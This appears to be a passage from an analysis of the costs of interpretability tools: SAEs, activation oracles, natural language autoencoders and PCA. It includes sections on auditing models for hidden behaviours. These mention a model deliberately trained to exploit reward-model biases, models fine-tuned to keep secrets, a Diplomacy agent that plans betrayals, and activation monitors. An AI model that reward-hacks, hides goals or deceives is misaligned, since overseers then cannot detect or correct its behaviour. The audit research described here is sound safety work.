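K* = F / (p × ΔG − r × R)

The table applies this to the token counts for the SAE and the method in which a language model lists differences and then summarises them. It assumes input and output tokens cost the same and varies only the language model's price.

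| What the analysis compares | Tokens with the SAE | Tokens without it | K* at $5 per million | K* at 50 cents | K* at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with many others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 71 | 740 | 11,000 |
| Answers with and without an added prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 120 | 1,400 | Never |
| Two models | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1,300 | 14,000 | 2 million |

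At 50 cents per million tokens, even the most favourable comparison saves about $12, so the SAE has to be used for about 740 analyses to break even. As language models get cheaper, the saving shrinks but the reader's cost stays the same. Below about 8 cents per million tokens, the comparison of prompts costs more with the SAE than without it. If GPU prices fell at the same rate, the SAE would still save something on each analysis, but the break-even number would rise almost in proportion, because most of F is staff time. A developer who already has training code and needs two days instead of two weeks has an F of about $2,200, and breaks even after about 190 comparisons of many models at 50 cents per million tokens.

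Reuse pays off much better when people ask many questions about the same large body of text. A language model that charges 50 cents per million tokens costs $500 per question to read a billion tokens. The SAE's reader costs about $185 once, and later questions need only a few new descriptions. The SAE breaks even after 18 questions, or after about 176 if the language model costs 5 cents per million tokens.

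A language model doesn't always have to read all the text, though. Reading a random 1% costs $5 per question and will show any common pattern. If each document has 1,000 tokens, the sample contains 10,000 documents, so a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 documents will appear about once and be easy to miss. The SAE is therefore most likely to save money when the patterns are rare and the collection is large.

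Another cheap alternative is to train a small SAE on embeddings, as HypotheSAEs does. This method can also look for differences between two datasets if the researcher uses the dataset's name as the outcome, as HypotheSAEs did with the two parties' speeches. It costs a few dollars, with almost no upfront cost, so a researcher could try it first. However, embeddings may miss patterns like the repeated phrases that the token-level SAE found.

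### Does an SAE find what a language model misses?

Saving tokens matters less if the SAE leads to discoveries that other methods miss. If each discovery is worth $500, an SAE that costs $8,600 pays for itself after 18. The Tulu-3 phrase would count as one such discovery, at least compared with the language-model method that the team tried.

A later comparison suggests that such discoveries may be uncommon when researchers look for differences between models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested a modified version of Jiang's method against an improved language-model method. They compared two fine-tuned models with their originals, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with each other, using answers to 1,000 real user prompts. The two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate on new answers, applied about as often,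 and were rated similarly interesting.

The two methods described the same changes at different levels. When the newer Gemini version used more tables, the language model detected the tables, while the SAE method detected more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language model detected that one fine-tuned model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Kempf and colleagues see the methods as complementary, with SAEs better suited to low-level details. In their results, Δq is near zero for this task, so the SAE would have to recover its training cost through cheaper analyses.

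An SAE did better in a study of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a Qwen model's play changed during training. They ran transcripts of its games through Gemma 3 27B with an already trained SAE from Gemma Scope 2, and separately had language models summarise the transcripts. They then tested whether each resulting hypothesis helped a language model tell early play from late play in 250-token samples.

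| Source of the hypothesis | Hypotheses that helped significantly |
|---|---|
| Groups of related SAE latents | 26 of 29 |
| Single SAE latents | 9 of 20 |
| Language-model summaries | 3 of 14 |

The short samples, of 250 tokens, probably favoured the SAE. One hypothesis from the summaries was that the model proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same players, and a sample that short would seldom show this. Three experts rated the summaries' hypotheses highly, partly for describing long-term strategy. In a second study with people, most of the language models' hypotheses proved "worse than useless", as did some SAE hypotheses that had seemed helpful, but other SAE hypotheses did help.

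Compute costs hardly matter in a case like this. The main dataset had 900 transcripts of about 50,000 tokens each, or 45 million tokens. At 50 cents per million, a language model could read them all for about $23. The SAE's reader would cost about $6, even though Yan and colleagues used overlapping passages, so it read most tokens twice. The training run cost about $30,000. A hypothesis that prevented one failed run would be worth far more than the $17 saved by using the SAE, so the team should choose whichever method gives better hypotheses, or use both.

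Language models can also test hypotheses themselves. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, an agent that proposes hypotheses and writes code to check them. It had the highest accuracy in 9 of 10 tests, with relative gains of 6% to 17% over earlier methods, including HypotheSAEs. One of its hypotheses was about how a comment ranked against others in the same discussion. An SAE that processes each comment separately has no latent for that ranking. Better agents may therefore reduce the SAE's advantage in quality even if token prices stay the same.

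### Looking inside the model

One of the models in Kempf's study had been fine-tuned to assume that its user was female. Neither method discovered this, because the assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers they analysed. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's activations might have exposed it.

When the concepts are not known in advance, an SAE trained on the model itself has the fewest competitors, unless a language model trained to describe activations can do the same job. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, gives an auditing agent a tool built on the same Goodfire SAE that Jiang and colleagues used. The tool runs the suspect model on 50 prompts and lists the most active latents, using their existing descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removes latents that concern only syntax and discards positions where the active latents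 don't form a coherent group. A second research project has therefore reused the SAE and its descriptions, though each audit still adds the cost of language-model calls.

Once trained, the SAE is often the part of an audit that uses the least compute. *SAE-Audit* (2026) uses one to check a language model's analysis of clinical trials. Computing the SAE's evidence takes one pass through Llama 3.1 8B, while the complete procedure calls other language models up to four times. Replacing the SAE with another source of evidence would save little compute per audit, so the SAE's evidence has to improve the audit enough to justify the compute used to train it.

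A company auditing its own model can easily calculate whether an SAE is worth its cost, but the main input, how much the SAE raises the chance of discovering a hidden behaviour, is unknown. If discovering one before release is worth $100,000 and the SAE raises that chance by ten percentage points, the expected gain of $10,000 covers the SAE's $8,600 cost in one audit. If the SAE raises the chance by only one point, the company needs nine audits to cover the cost before it switches to an unrelated model.

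## Would another reusable tool be a fairer rival?

A company that spreads the cost of an SAE over a hundred tasks has to treat every other tool it trains once in the same way. If the SAE costs F_S upfront and a reusable rival costs F_R, the SAE comes out ahead once

K × (v·Δq + Δm) > F_S − F_R

so the SAE has to repay only the difference between the two upfront costs. Against a tool that takes minutes to make, that is nearly the whole of F_S. Against a language model trained to read activations, it can be close to zero.

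### Cheap dictionaries

The cheapest dictionary is the set of raw neurons, the individual entries of an activation, which are free to read but seldom clear.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most after that, and so on, up to 3,584 directions in the worked example. Collecting activations from 10 million tokens takes 9.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs and the analysis adds less than 1%, so the GPU bill is about 19 cents. Adding a day of an engineer's time brings F_R to about $800. An SAE that serves 100 tasks must then be worth about $82 more per task than PCA. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, coordinates from a standard matrix decomposition were better detectors than single SAE latents, which gives some reason to doubt that an SAE would be worth that much more.

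Clustering assigns each activation to the nearest of a set of typical activations. It works like an SAE with exactly one active latent of fixed strength. A French text about living rooms therefore gets a single label, which can cover both facts only if there is a cluster for that combination.

A dictionary can also consist of real activations. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* describes one for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One entry is the model's activation on the word "How" at the start of a headline, and the entry also responds to "How" in other headings and questions. The published examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how many entries are this clear.

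### What does training add to a random dictionary?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose weights were partly fixed at random values. The experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries of 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. If a benchmark measures what an SAE has learned, the ordinary SAE should score much higher.

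The table gives their results for one SAE design with about 160 active latents per token. The probing columns show the accuracy of a classifier that uses the best one or five latents. For the editing score, the researchers replace some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

| Version | What training can change | Variance explained | Probe, one latent | Probe, five latents | Editing |
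|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Encoder; decoder directions only slightly | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | Encoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | Decoder and activation thresholds | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Descriptions of the latents were also nearly as accurate for the soft-frozen version as for the trained one, at 0.88 and 0.90.

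Guessing scores 0.50 on the probing test, so with one latent, the frozen decoder achieves 87% of the trained SAE's margin over chance, even though its directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck. Selecting latents with labels will find those matches, so a good score is weak evidence that training the dictionary was worth the money.

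But the paper's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. The paper uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across 30 comparisons per test, the trained SAE was significantly better 21 times on one-latent probing, 20 times on editing and all 30 times on variance explained. These comparisons used only three training runs per version. At layer 19 of the same model, the trained SAE beat the best baseline by 5 to 8 percentage points on one-latent probing.

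The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Training had to keep each direction d at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction r. At the limit,

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is perpendicular to r and training can choose it freely. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room to learn. When the team raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the share of u to 0.31, editing fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and one-latent probing from 0.659 to 0.637. Those are small losses, so the leeway explains only part of the result.

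Some of the similarity comes from the editing test itself. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and its latents classified no better than chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

The team's other experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the rarer concepts, which are the ones a company is likely to need it for.

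A developer would still have to pay for training, since each frozen SAE took about 12 hours on an A100 GPU, or $36 at $3 an hour. Freezing the decoder skips one of the six large multiplications in a training step, which would cut the compute in the worked example by only about 6%. The team also examined untrained SAEs on an image model. Trained latents showed clearer concepts than random ones at two of the four layers, but at the other two, many were as ambiguous as the random ones.

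Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. The results don't change the earlier comparisons with probes, because those measured how well a detector works, whether or not its latents correspond to real concepts. The results matter more for discovery, where people treat a latent's description as evidence about the model. A team that credits an SAE with a finding could train a frozen SAE with similar compute and check whether it leads to the same finding.

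### Models that answer questions about activations

A language model can also learn to read another model's activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this approach, LatentQA, in 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, each LatentQA training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. A prompt gives the target model some property, such as talking like a pirate. The reader model receives the resulting activations and learns to answer questions such as "What tone is the assistant using?" Another language model writes the prompts, questions and answers.

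Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on more varied data. They added seven yes-or-no classification tasks and an exercise in which the reader sees a run of activations and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after it. That exercise needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Their oracle is a copy of the target model with a low-rank fine-tune. It reads a question containing placeholder tokens, and after its second layer the program adds the activation v to its own activation h at each placeholder:

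h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same norm as h, so the oracle can take activations from any layer, differences between activations, or an SAE's dictionary directions.

Training an oracle took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B, or about $30 and $270 at $3 an hour. The SAE in the worked example takes 83 GPU-hours for a model close to Qwen3-8B's size. An oracle has no latents to describe, so training the Qwen3-8B one and paying an engineer for two weeks costs about $8,030 upfront, roughly $1,000 less than the SAE. This excludes the cost of writing the training questions.

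The oracles also did well in tests of whether an auditor can extract a secret from a model. One set of models gave hints about a word they would never say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On a test of hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such method. On a third test, where the model had learned to assume its user's gender, the oracle also beat the best earlier method of this kind, which used an SAE. But on one of the three tests, the oracle did worse than having the model complete a user's message beginning "The secret is", which needs no trained tool.

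The oracles' training data included no activations from fine-tuned models, but the models with secrets were all fine-tuned. An oracle may therefore work without retraining after a model update, as SAEs often do.

Oracles can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented details and vague answers among their main faults. An oracle can also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that, in which case it may add nothing a reader couldn't get from the text. To discourage this, Bauer and colleagues had a language model split a chain of reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. With this and other changes, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435 (zero is chance), but the oracle still frequently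 invented details.

Asking the same question several times helps filter out wrong answers. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When the team took ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. For 1,000 questions, the developer would get about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong, at ten times the running cost.

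An oracle has the same weakness as an SAE when the concept already has a name. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on specific tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. They recommend oracles for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning.

### Translating activations into text

With an oracle, somebody has to think of the question. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation without being asked anything specific. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model. The first turns an activation x into a passage of text z, and the second, R, tries to rebuild x from the text alone. Training reduces

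‖x − R(z)‖²

This is the SAE's reconstruction error, with text in place of the list of latents. The formula doesn't require the text to make sense, so the team first trains both copies on summaries written by Claude. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first copy for text that leads to a good reconstruction and penalizes it for drifting too far from its starting point. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

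For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. That is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,730, excluding the initial training. Scaling the worked example's SAE to a model of this size gives about 200 GPU-hours, so an NLA takes roughly three times as much GPU time as an SAE. With $800 for describing the SAE's latents and two weeks of staff time for each tool, the totals are about $9,400 for the SAE and $9,700 for the NLA.

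Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the two directly. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the reward model, the program that scored its answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had been trained on documents about an invented research paper reporting that reward models prefer this. An AI agent had to find the reason for such behaviour using either an SAE or an NLA from the same layer, both trained only on general text.

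Agents with the NLA could identify the cause even without access to the model's training data. The SAE didn't reliably help in any version of the test. It had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model's biases.

The comparison favours the NLA because its weights began as a copy of the suspect model, which had already been trained on the documents about the invented paper, while the SAE was trained from scratch on the general text. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the suspect model's own data. An auditor would normally start an NLA from the model under audit, so it would have the same advantage in practice. However, the test covers only one model and one hidden goal. An NLA from a later layer missed the central idea, so a company might have to train more than one.

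NLA explanations also contain false details. Their claims are more reliable when they describe the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recur across neighbouring tokens. An SAE can help check them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 reported the right answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA explanation suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A graph of SAE latents confirmed this, showing that a latent for "ends with 91" was active on the original problem.

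### Reading every token or asking a few questions

The two kinds of tool differ far more in running cost than in upfront cost. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, while an SAE needs one pass through its encoder. The table applies the worked example's prices to a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each and assumes as before that writing a token costs 50 times as much as reading one.

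| What the tool does | GPU cost per million conversations |
|---|---|
| One SAE latent on every token | Under 1 cent |
| Full SAE encoder on every token | $2 |
| One oracle question per conversation, about 50 tokens, with a 20-token answer | $41 |
| One NLA explanation per conversation | $960 |
| An NLA explanation of every token | $960,000 |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run an NLA on every token of a large training run, and impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They think SAEs or linear probes might scale that far.

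At a million conversations a day, an SAE that worked as well as the oracle would save $39 a day and recover its extra $1,000 cost in about 26 days. A developer who investigates 50 strange transcripts a year would spend very little on running either tool, and should choose the one that gives better explanations. On present evidence, an NLA or an oracle is more likely to do so.

Anthropic increasingly needs both monitoring and investigation. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the company's interpretability team now puts less effort into a full account of how models work and more into research likely to improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss it. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations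 directly. Another reason is that the team increasingly needs to investigate unwanted behaviour, which often means working out what drove a model's decision.

Some newer tools avoid generating text. The Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, is a linear map that shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Researchers fit it once per layer by averaging how small changes in the activation affect later activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that is still a single linear map per layer and found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Their results are preliminary and include no comparison with SAEs. In the worked example, applying such a map takes about 26 million FLOPs per token, a fortieth of a full SAE encoder pass, though converting the result into scores for every word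 in the vocabulary takes more.

A developer can also combine a cheap tool with an expensive one. Suppose running an SAE on a billion tokens costs $2 and flags one in 100,000 as unusual. Explaining those 10,000 tokens with an NLA costs about $10, while explaining the full billion would cost $960,000. The SAE is useful here when nobody knows what to flag; otherwise, a linear probe can do the flagging.
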